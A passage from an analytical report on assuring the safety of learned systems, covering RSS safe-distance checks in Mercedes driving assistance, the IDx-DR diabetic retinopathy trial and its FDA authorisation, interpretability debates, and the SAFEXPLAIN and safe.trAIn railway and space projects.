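or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration while it responds, *b* is the least braking it will then apply, and *B* is the hardest braking of the car in front.

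Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 + 0.25 = 12.75 metres while it responds and reaches 26 m/s. It then needs 26²/8 = 84.5 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 25²/16 = 39.1 metres. The safe gap is 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres.

Most of the 58-metre gap comes from the assumption that the rear car may brake less hard than the car in front. If the rear car could always brake at 8 m/s² as well, 16 metres would be enough. Somebody has to choose these values, and the choice trades safety against traffic flow, because other drivers move into a gap of 58 metres.

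A checker calculates whether the network's plan would bring the car closer than *d* to the one in front, and brakes if it would. The rule fits in a few lines of ordinary code, so developers can trace it to a requirement and test every branch. In contract terms, the checker guarantees that the car will not run into the one in front, provided that its values for the gap, both speeds and the grip of the road are accurate.

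Meeting that proviso depends on perception. If perception reports the front car's speed as 28 m/s when it is really 25, the formula gives 48 metres, ten too few. If the road is icy under the rear car and it can brake at only 2.9 m/s², the safe gap grows to 90 metres. If perception misses the front car, the rule cannot be applied. RSS therefore moves the hard part of the safety argument into perception without solving it, but assessors then know which measurements matter and how accurate they must be.

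### What the standards and the UN rules require

ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions, grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest (the reverse of aviation's order). Developers may split an ASIL D requirement between two parts of a system and build one, such as the driving network, to ordinary quality standards, if the other meets ASIL D and the two are sufficiently independent. This provision explains much of the appeal of a separate safety stack. A requirement's grade depends partly on how easily a driver could prevent the harm, so a Level 2 car can have lower grades than a driverless one.

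| Document | What developers have to show | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software leave no unreasonable risk, and the checker is independent of what it checks | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Limits of sensors and algorithms, such as glare, leave no unreasonable risk even when nothing is broken | Published in 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements for the learned parts, suitable data, and an argument that connects the evidence to the requirements | Published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step short of a full standard |
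| UN rules on automated driving | A safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in service | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |

The ISO documents are voluntary, though car makers usually follow them. The UN rules can become law. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. There are two versions because countries work under two treaties. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists one as UN Regulation 185, under which an authority approves each vehicle type. The other, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, is a global technical regulation for countries that do not use UN type approval, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. It requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and to show that the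 system can safely perform the entire driving task. New UN regulations usually take more than half a year to enter into force, so Regulation 185 will probably do so in early 2027.

Both apply only to systems that drive without supervision, so they don't cover the CLA's city function, which in Europe falls under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance. The new rules will apply to the driverless S-Class that, according to Se, Mercedes and NVIDIA announced in January 2026 for robotaxi services. Its safety case could no longer rely on a driver to correct both systems. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

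### When both systems miss the same car

The two systems in the CLA share a good deal of hardware. Mercedes lists ten cameras, five radars and twelve ultrasonic sensors, which all send raw data to one high-performance computer. Se found no public mention of a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. NVIDIA claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Radar helps when low sun blinds a camera, but if the network and the safety stack use the same camera, both may miss the sign at the junction.

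Even a small overlap between the network's failures and the checker's can let many more dangerous plans through. Suppose the network proposes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours and the checker misses one dangerous plan in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a dangerous plan gets through once in a million hours. If 1% of the dangerous plans instead arise in conditions where both systems fail, the checker misses about 1.1% of dangerous plans, and one gets through about every 91,000 hours, eleven times as often.

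Press test drives in late 2026 produced incidents that a checker should prevent. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test of the new highway function in which the car failed to detect a vehicle approaching fast in the left lane and began to move into its path. The reporter had to grab the wheel. If the other car was doing 35 m/s and the Mercedes 25 m/s, RSS with the values used above would forbid the lane change unless the gap was at least 141 metres. But a system could have applied that rule only if it had detected the other car. An outsider cannot tell whether the safety stack also missed the car or was not checking lane changes.

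Overruling the network can also be dangerous. Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* reports that the car detected a stop sign that did not exist and stopped in the middle of a street. A checker that brakes too readily causes more of these stops, so developers cannot simply make it stricter. A few hours of press driving cannot show how often such errors happen, but in both cases the driver was the last safeguard. Rivers (2026), in *Mercedes Now Available With Hands-Free Highway Driving In The U.S*, warns that systems like this can lull drivers into a false sense of security.

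Separating the two systems further makes them less likely to fail together. Mobileye has developed two perception systems, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each meant to be sufficient for driving the car without the other. NVIDIA's planned Level 4 design, as Se describes it, has two computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar. But two perception networks trained on recordings of the same roads may still both fail to recognise an overturned lorry, even if one uses a camera and the other a lidar.

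Developers could measure the overlap between the network's failures and the checker's by collecting the network's dangerous plans and counting how many the checker stops. By the 3/n rule, the checker would have to stop all of 3,000 dangerous plans to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000. If the network produces one dangerous plan per 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 takes three million hours of driving, or nearly three and a half years for 100 cars driving day and night. Collecting them takes longer if the network drives better. Simulation can supply dangerous plans much faster, but only for conditions that somebody has thought to simulate.

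## An eye-disease test built from lesion detectors

Counting the dangerous errors of a driving system can take millions of hours. A medical test's errors are easier to count, because a few hundred patients can include many who have the disease, and specialists can establish which ones. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relied on such a count in April 2018 when it authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects eye disease in photographs. IDx-DR was the first medical AI system authorised to give a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore.

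IDx-DR tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the retina at the back of the eye. According to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), more than 24,000 people in the United States lose their vision to the disease each year. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. IDx-DR lets the staff of an ordinary doctor's practice test patients on the spot.

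### One detector for each sign of disease

An image-based network goes directly from a photograph of the retina to a diagnosis, with no intermediate steps that a doctor would recognise. Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, chose to build the test from lesion detectors instead.

1. An operator takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the fovea, the point of sharpest vision.
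2. One algorithm checks the focus, colour, exposure and field of view, and tells the operator within seconds whether to try again. After three failed attempts the operator widens the patient's pupils with drops.
3. Separate detectors search for the lesions by which doctors recognise the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), haemorrhages and exudates (fatty deposits).
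4. Another trained algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result: more than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected.

All the detectors except the one for microaneurysms are convolutional neural networks, which the developers trained on over a million patches of retinal images. The design still depends on learning, but divides it into parts with a medical meaning. An engineer can therefore check the haemorrhage detector against haemorrhages that experts have marked, which is a narrower task than checking whether the system correctly identifies ill patients.

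Abràmoff and colleagues call the design "physiologically plausible". They expect it to cope better with small disturbances because the detectors partly overlap. They also expect less risk of ethnic bias because the lesions look the same in patients of every background. Shah, Lynch and colleagues add in *Susceptibility to misdiagnosis of adversarial images* (2018) that the detectors' outputs explain the final result.

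A simple model with invented numbers shows how overlapping evidence can make failure more gradual. Suppose the system reports disease when it finds at least three lesions, and a slightly blurred picture lowers its chance of finding each lesion from 90% to 50%. If the detections are independent, the system still detects the disease 98% of the time in an eye with twelve lesions, but in an eye with only four, its success rate drops from 95% to 31%. The design therefore protects patients with advanced disease much better than those with borderline disease.

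Separate lesion detectors also give engineers specific parts to check when results are wrong. In the trial described below, IDx-DR raised fewer false alarms in patients over 65 than in younger ones. Abràmoff and colleagues suspect that a reflective membrane, common in younger eyes, resembles exudates. Half of the 26 patients with drusen (pale deposits that come with ageing) or a related form of wear got a positive result, compared with 29% of all patients. Some of them may also have had retinopathy, but engineers would have reason to check the exudate detector.

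The explanation is less useful to the doctor, since the device reports only the image quality and whether disease is present. The last algorithm is itself learned, so a correct list of lesions doesn't guarantee that the system weighs them as a specialist would.

### Altered photographs

Shah and colleagues compared the two designs on adversarial images, which are pictures that someone has changed very slightly to cause an error. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker pushes the network towards a wrong answer, changes the pixel slightly in that direction, and repeats. A limited number of pixels change, each by a fraction of its brightness, so the picture still looks the same.

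According to Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks, Shah and colleagues used one image-based network to calculate the changes, then gave the altered photographs to two other systems. A second image-based network lost 45% of its accuracy, and the lesion-based system lost 0.6%.

The gap is large, but the test favoured the lesion-based system. The attack targeted an image-based network, and such attacks often carry over to networks that work in a similar way. Nobody attacked the lesion detectors directly, although most of them are convolutional networks too. Three of the researchers also worked at IDx, and Abràmoff was a co-author. The result is good evidence that the two designs do not fail on the same altered pictures, but weaker evidence that the lesion-based design is hard to fool. It does not show how either design copes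 with ordinary problems such as a cataract.

### Nine hundred patients

For the trial, IDx enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. An outside firm locked the software and kept IDx away from it until the data were final.

The diagnoses used to score IDx-DR came from a reading centre in Wisconsin that has long set the standard for such trials. Certified photographers used a different camera from IDx-DR's to take wide stereo pictures, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and added a three-dimensional scan of the retina's centre. Three experts graded the pictures without knowing IDx-DR's result.

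| | IDx-DR: detected | IDx-DR: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None or mild | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The test detected 87.4% of patients with the eye disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 89.5% of the others (its specificity). The researchers had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. After a planned correction for this, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. The targets, which the company had discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85% and 82.5%.

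The trial met its sensitivity target of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The formal statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 77.5%, which it did.

IDx-DR could read the pictures of 96.1% of the patients the centre had graded. Of the 33 patients whose pictures it rejected, ten had the disease. Rejected patients go to an eye specialist. IDx's chief executive defended this rule in MedCity News' *What happens when AI fails* (2018), arguing that the risk of an abnormality is too high. If the ten referrals of patients with the disease count as detections, the system catches 183 of 208 cases, or 88%.

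Another 40 patients had no usable grading from the centre. When the researchers assumed that IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity fell to 80.7%. The paper reports that 28% of the patients who could be analysed were Black, compared with 47% of those who could not. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand trials, yet the paper describes the difference in race as not significant. Clouded lenses were also far more common among the patients who could not be analysed. The claim that the test works equally well for everyone is therefore based on patients whose eyes were easier to photograph.

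Most of the 25 missed cases were less urgent. IDx-DR detected every patient whose retinopathy was above the lowest grade that counts as more than mild, so the patients it missed had that grade or swelling of the central retina. It detected 47 of the 51 patients whose sight was threatened, as judged by photographs and scans together.

### What the FDA relied on

Because no similar device existed, IDx used the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device and writes rules for it. Makers of later devices can then apply by comparing theirs with one already on the market. The FDA gives its reasons in *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces in full.

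The trial is the main evidence, but the FDA also reviewed a hazard analysis, software requirements, traceability documents and tests of the software from single units up to the complete system, much as an aviation authority would. In a small study of consistency, three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each on two cameras, and for 23 of the patients every readable set of pictures gave the same result. Other tests showed that newly trained staff could take good enough pictures.

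The FDA devotes two sentences to the lesion detectors. It notes that the design can analyse the disease features that matter to a retina specialist, and that IDx will make later improvements within "a consistent medically relevant framework". The remark about improvements appears next to a protocol that defines which changes to the algorithm require a new application, so perhaps the design reassured the FDA about future versions. But the FDA's list of what protects patients from a missed diagnosis consists of clinical testing, software verification, the change protocol and labelling. It does not include explanations or the experiment with altered pictures.

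A component that misses one case in eight would not be acceptable in a flight control system. The FDA accepted that miss rate for this test because retinopathy progresses slowly, patients should return for further tests, and a false alarm leads only to an examination they should have anyway. The alternative also misses many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases.

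According to the FDA's summary, IDx-DR gives nearly the same answer every time it examines the same eye, which weakens the argument from repeat testing. If each test had an independent one-in-eight chance of missing the disease, two in a row would miss it only once in 64. Because the results are not independent, a second test helps mainly because the disease has had time to get worse.

### Systems that came later

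The FDA's rules apply to any software that evaluates eye images for screening. They require a full description of the algorithm but do not prescribe its structure. A company that uses a single network to go from image to diagnosis has to produce the same kinds of evidence as IDx did, chiefly sensitivity and specificity under realistic conditions, with confidence intervals.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) recounts that EyeArt, made by Eyenuk, received clearance in 2020. Its main trial gave a sensitivity of about 95.5% and a specificity of about 85%, so it found a larger share of cases than IDx-DR but raised more false alarms. AEYE Health received clearance for AEYE-DS in 2022. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, most of them from the company, describe three prospective studies with over 1,200 patients in total in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*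 (2026). The evidence for both systems is again performance on patients.

EyeArt has also had much larger tests on stored pictures. *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) used 101,710 visits to 404 primary care clinics and found that sensitivity and specificity were both about 91%. The team included Eyenuk employees. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt reached a sensitivity of 95.7% on 30,405 consecutive screening visits in England.

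These percentages do not rank the systems, since a system with a higher score may simply have been tested against an easier reference standard. Abràmoff and colleagues report that an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, ten points higher than in their trial. Experts in the laboratory study judged the same pictures as the software, while those in the trial had better pictures and a scan, so they found disease that the software's pictures might not show.

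*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven algorithms on the same images from American veterans. The test covered more than 23,000 patients and 311,000 images, according to HealthExec. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Six of the algorithms were less accurate than the human screeners, and only one matched them, according to UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently*. The test shows that good results in a company's own study may not carry over to another clinic, but it doesn't show whether lesion detectors help, because the researchers did not publish which product was which.

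The FDA limits this risk by narrowly defining the conditions in which a device may be used. IDx-DR's authorisation covers only one camera model and only adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy. The company later wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye, with less contrast and a narrower view of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new trial it ran for this camera at eight practices in 2023.

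*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* repeats the manufacturer's figure of over 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. The clearest benefit in practice is that more people get tested. In ACCESS, a randomised trial among young people with diabetes, everyone offered an autonomous AI test completed the screening, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist as usual. Accuracy in daily use is harder to establish because nobody routinely re-examines patients the software has cleared, so missed cases can go unnoticed until a later examination.

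The company also accepts some of the consequences. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous medical AI partly by whether its creator takes on the medical liability.

### A tissue map between the scanner and the diagnosis

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that also includes a readable stage. One network labels every point of a three-dimensional retinal scan as one of fifteen classes, which include layers of the retina, fluid and other signs of disease, and faults in the image. A second network receives only this tissue map and recommends how urgently a specialist should see the patient.

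The researchers trained the first network on 877 hand-labelled scans and the second on 14,884 maps with a known outcome. The recommendation was wrong for 5.5% of the 997 test patients, which was as good as the best specialists in the comparison.

On scans from a different make of scanner, whose images look different, the system at first got 46.6% of its recommendations wrong. The researchers then labelled 152 scans from the new machine and retrained the first network, leaving the second unchanged. The error fell to 3.4% on 116 patients.

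The tissue map works like a contract, because the second network assumes a correct map and does not depend on the machine that made the scan. If a new scanner causes distribution shift, this modular design could let an assessor keep the evidence about the second network and ask for new evidence only about the first. A doctor can also inspect the map and notice, for example, that the system has mistaken a shadow for fluid.

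The 46.6% is equally important because the readable stage did not prevent the failure, and nobody would have known its extent without a test on the new scanner. The evidence came from stored scans, so it is closer to the laboratory study of IDx-DR than to its trial.

### Readable models or better trials

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a strong case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions…* (2019). She argues that an explanation added after training cannot match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

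Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, simple models often do as well as complex ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a secret commercial score used in American courts. She wants developers to be required to show that no readable model performs equally well before they use an opaque one for serious decisions.

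Her case is weaker for images, because individual pixels mean nothing on their own. She points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but a person still has to judge how the two are similar. IDx-DR only partly meets her demand, since people can read its intermediate results but not the workings of its detectors.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They doubt that today's methods can justify a decision about an individual patient. Besides the faults of heat maps described earlier in connection with VeriX, they point out that doctors have to interpret the maps themselves. A bright patch in a heat map of a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output but not which feature of that area mattered, and a doctor tends to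 assume that it was whatever she would have noticed there. They recommend thorough validation on patients instead, and would reserve explanations for developers and auditors looking for faults.

This criticism applies only partly to a list of lesions, because the list gives a finding as well as a location. Its value depends on whether the haemorrhage detector responds to haemorrhages, and showing that it does requires validation. So the two positions are closer in practice than their titles suggest, at least for designs whose parts engineers can test separately.

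*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026) argues that even an approximate explanation added afterwards can make doctors working with AI more accurate and help them justify their decisions. This only applies when a doctor reads the explanation, and IDx-DR is meant to make the diagnosis without a doctor.

### Newer guidance

The FDA has moved in the same direction as the medical critics. Its draft guidance of January 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that makers describe their data, report performance for subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor the device in use. It treats explanations as useful but warns that a display can mislead its intended users if it hasn't been tested with them.

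The agency reissued separate guidance on change control plans in August 2025. A maker's application can describe future changes to a model and the tests each must pass, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. This goes further than IDx's 2018 protocol, which set out when a new application would be necessary. Retraining a learned component may invalidate earlier evidence, and the plans address this by requiring every new version to pass tests that the agency has already agreed to.

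Under American law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a retinal test remains a device even if its maker can show every lesion behind the result.

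## SAFEXPLAIN: explainable networks for trains, cars and spacecraft

The FDA could rely on a trial of IDx-DR because about a quarter of the patients in the analysis had the disease. A train rarely meets a person on the track, so a railway authority cannot ask for a similar trial. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, tried to supply other evidence for the safety of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) in trains, cars and spacecraft.

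The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) coordinated the six partners. *Making AI explainable and traceable for critical autonomous systems*, an entry in the European Commission's CORDIS research database, describes their roles. BSC contributed expertise in computing hardware, the Swedish institute RISE in AI, and the research centre Ikerlan in functional safety, which means preventing harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. Ikerlan also ran the railway case, while the companies NavInfo Europe and AIKO ran the car and space cases. Exida Development supplied industrial tools and certification experts.

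The project claimed that deep learning could meet functional-safety standards if developers could explain why a network satisfies its requirements and trace the evidence from end to end.

### A life cycle and three levels of use

Safety engineers usually follow a V-model. They refine system requirements into software requirements and then into code, down the left side of the V, and then work up the right side, testing each piece against the requirements at the same level. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to this process that adds phases for learned components. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the project's account of its work up to March 2024, the new life cycle covers choosing training and validation data, training the network, and running it in service.

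With such a process, an assessor could trace a requirement, such as detecting a crouching child at dusk, to the pictures collected for it and the tests that use them. As in aviation, the assessor still could not trace the requirement to particular weights in the network.

The project also designed architectures for three levels of reliance on the network. At the lowest level, the network provides extra safety information, such as a warning on a train driver's screen. At the middle level, it helps manage safety, perhaps by requesting braking, which conventional equipment can also request. At the highest level, it performs the safety function itself, for example by determining that the track ahead is clear.

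insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025), a reprint of the centre's announcement, describes a small demonstrator in which the network influences a decision but does not make it alone. That fits the middle level. The software released with it, SAFEXPLAIN (2025), surrounds the network with four functions: supervision, a decision function, diagnostics and monitoring, and safety control.

### Checks around the network

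CORDIS describes three checks on whether a prediction deserves trust. The first looks for input unlike the training data, such as a dog in front of a network trained to recognise only people. The second tests whether the model is reliable on an input that does resemble the training data. The third tests whether the input contains enough information, which it may not if several objects overlap. The remedies are, respectively, new kinds of training data, a better model and a better view of the scene, and an engineer could not tell which one to try from a single confidence score.

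Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Safexplain* describes another layer, software that runs redundant and diverse versions of AI models. Two identical copies of a network can reveal a hardware fault, because a flipped bit in one copy changes only that copy's answer, but if the network misjudges an image, both copies give the same wrong answer. To catch those errors, the copies have to differ, for instance by working from slightly shifted versions of the picture.

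If a network misses a person in 2% of images, and half of those misses also occur on the shifted version, a train that brakes when either copy reports a person misses the person in 1% of images. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 0.04%. This kind of diversity protects much better against faults in the chip than against faults in the training, and a safety case should count the two kinds of fault separately.

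A correct answer can be useless if it arrives late. The project ran its cases on NVIDIA Orin, a chip on which many programs share memory, so the time one program takes depends on what else is running. The project's overview paper, *SAFEXPLAIN*, proposes first configuring the chip to be as predictable as possible, then timing the program over many runs and using statistics to estimate how often it will exceed a given time.

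Rare delays are difficult to detect by testing. If a particular clash over memory happens once in 100,000 runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it, and an estimate from those runs would then be too optimistic. A paper by Blau Manau, Sergi Vilardell and colleagues, which CORDIS's *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI* lists for the project, is about detecting such small groups of slow runs.

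### The railway demonstrator

Ikerlan's case concerns driverless trains. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes a plan to use deep-learning components, including computer vision, to detect people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, and to estimate where they are. These components perform the safety function together with conventional safety software. The railway version of the small demonstrator has a less demanding task. It looks for anomalies in signalling or onboard equipment, so its success would be little evidence that the planned system can find people on the track.

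Applied to a train on an open line, the project's building blocks could work like this:

1. Diagnostics check that the camera is working and that the latest image arrived on time.
2. Two differing copies of the network search the image for people and obstacles and estimate their distance.
3. Supervision applies the three trust checks.
4. The decision function calls for braking if either copy reports something on the track, and lets the train continue if both report a clear track and the checks pass. Otherwise the result is "unknown".
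5. Safety control operates the brakes. If the result stays "unknown", it slows the train until it can stop within the distance the camera covers reliably. With 100 metres of clear view and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², that means about 43 km/h.

The train in the earlier examples needs about 550 metres to stop from 100 km/h, and its detector reaches 800 metres. That leaves nine seconds, or 90 images at ten a second, so the train does not have to react to a single bad image. If it did, and the checks wrongly rejected 1% of images, it would react needlessly about every ten seconds. Waiting for several images removes random errors, but not errors caused by fog or a dirty lens, which affect all 90 images.

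The doors are probably the easier half of the task because many train doors already reopen when their edges meet resistance, which gives engineers a backup that does not involve learning. No backup that simple can detect an obstacle 700 metres away.

The explanations could help before the train runs by showing whether the network responds to a person or to something often found near people, such as a platform edge, though the 2023 railway plan claimed only that explainability "may help". This part of the project concerned building explainable AI into the machine-learning life cycle.

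By March 2024 the partners had moved all three cases onto the chip. In September 2025 exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) added descriptions of how each system should behave in specific situations, which testers need in order to agree on what counts as a failure. The summaries by CORDIS and insideHPC describe a reasonable design, but they don't show how well it works because they include no detection rate, false-alarm rate or stopping distance for the train.

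The plan also called for an independent assessment by outside experts. CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had assessed the safety life cycle positively by March 2024, but does not name them or explain what they examined. Like the certificate for NVIDIA's development process, approval of a life cycle does not show that a particular detector is safe.

### Cars and spacecraft

NavInfo Europe led the automotive case. insideHPC describes the car version of the small demonstrator as "envisioned to support" assisted braking, and gives no network architecture or measured result. Timing matters more for cars than for trains. A car at 50 km/h on a dry road needs about 12 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, the system has 0.9 seconds to recognise her and apply the brakes.

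The space case is the best documented. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* describes a spacecraft that approaches another satellite to dock, using a network to estimate the target's position and orientation from greyscale camera images. Redundant components, diagnostics and a supervisor surround the network. At a public event in Barcelona, AIKO simulated the approach with sensor noise, delayed images and deliberate disturbances to the model. The diagnostics detected every anomaly, while the safety control module kept assessing whether docking was still feasible.

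AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality" goes well beyond this evidence. AIKO does not report how many anomalies it injected, how often the diagnostics raised false alarms or how accurate the position estimates were. If there were 30 anomalies, detecting all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to one in ten, by the 3/n rule. AIKO's staff also chose the anomalies, so the test does not cover faults they did not anticipate.

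The demonstration doesn't show that explanations are needed either. A timestamp reveals a delayed image, simple image statistics reveal many kinds of noise, and a checksum or a second copy can reveal an altered model. SAFEXPLAIN's tools may have detected subtler versions of these faults than conventional diagnostics would have, but AIKO reports no comparison.

### The German project and its 22 concerns

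Siemens and 16 partners worked on a similar railway problem in the safe.trAIn project, which focused on a regional train at grade of automation 4. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* explains that trains at this grade have no driving staff on board, though a control centre can intervene. Railway News' *Driverless Trains* (2022) reports €23 million in funding for the project, partly from the German government.

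The project had little guidance from railway standards. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report that the newest software standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128, discusses the difficulties of AI only abstractly and in an annex. Both work at Siemens, so this is the project's own account.

The project started by listing everything about machine learning that might undermine safety, rather than with explanation, and tried to show that each item was under control. The method comes from *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024). Engineers first break a concern down for the particular use. For a regional train, "lack of robustness" includes failures in fog and heavy rain, which do not affect a vehicle inside a factory. They then set a testable requirement, for example that the detector misses at most a stated share of people when visibility is 200 metres.

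Choosing that share is the weak step because, as Zeller and Schnitzer concede, the effect of a concern on the whole train's safety may be hard to determine. A team of railway, safety and AI experts therefore has to use its judgement. In the TaxiNet studies, researchers could derive the tolerable errors from a model of the aircraft and its controller. A similar calculation for the train would give the experts' threshold a firmer basis.

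The project sorted 22 concerns, and the table groups them by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Tests of the trained model | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Checks on the data | Bias, inaccurate labels, insufficient coverage, poor division into training and test sets |
| Reviews, documentation and established development practice | Operational design domain, performance requirements, development records, transparency to users and others, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, model design, integration |
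| Tests on the hardware and in the field | Hardware problems, operational data problems |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift, since people on the track will not change much during a train's life |

The four concerns without a demonstrated answer are among the most important for a driverless train. For corner cases, engineers need to find rare situations within the operational design domain and reliably detect situations outside the training data. For data drift, they need a monitor that detects changes in conditions or performance in real time. Methods for such monitoring exist, but the project had not applied them to the train. The project did not work on uncertainty.

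The gap between synthetic and real images affects the project's other results too. According to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, the partners developed the driverless system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field. Researchers can measure how much simulated images differ from real ones, but Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates that the gap is absent. Until someone demonstrates this, good results in the virtual test field are only provisional evidence of how the system would perform on a real line.

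The project produced an example safety case limited to certain functions. Zeller and Schnitzer say it was also assessed, but they don't name the assessor. In an abstract for a Safety-Critical Systems Club talk, Lennart Kilian of Siemens Mobility says that safe.trAIn "demonstrated routes to a viable safety case". That is fair if it means the project showed ways to reach such a safety case, not that it completed one. Part of the work has also reached standardisation. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, started two specifications, one on terminology and one on operational design domains.

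### Did the explanations add anything?

Explainability is one of 22 concerns in safe.trAIn, and Zeller and Schnitzer consider existing evaluation methods sufficient to deal with it. They do not report that an explanation uncovered a fault in the detector or reduced its errors. A detector could pass an explainability evaluation and still fail in the corner cases.

Much of what SAFEXPLAIN runs on the moving train or spacecraft is monitoring rather than explanation. A warning that an image differs from the training data is useful, but it does not explain why the network reported an empty track. The published summaries do not separate monitoring from explanation, so they do not show what explanations contributed beyond the monitors and the redundant copies.

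The monitors may prove to be SAFEXPLAIN's more useful contribution to railways. Zeller and Schnitzer take three kinds of uncertainty from a 2023 paper by Brando and colleagues, which CORDIS lists among SAFEXPLAIN's publications: domain uncertainty (unfamiliar conditions), epistemic uncertainty (limits of the model's knowledge) and aleatoric uncertainty (ambiguity in the input). These appear to match SAFEXPLAIN's three trust checks, so the checks might fill one of the gaps the German project left open. Someone would first have to measure how many dangerous errors they catch on railway images.

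Redundancy has been used in safety cases for longer than explanation has, and some researchers rely on it alone. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) analyses a system for low-speed freight trains that has a voter and three independent modules with two detection channels each. It finds the hazard rate acceptable for some uses under "certain not unreasonable assumptions". Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, as it did in Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs.

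Explanations might help show whether two networks are likely to fail in different ways. If an engineer could show that one network recognises people by their outline and another by their movement, an assessor would have some reason to expect different mistakes. If both depended on bright clothing, the second network would add little protection against missing someone in a dark coat. Explanations would still be only supporting evidence, since two networks can use different features and both fail in fog.

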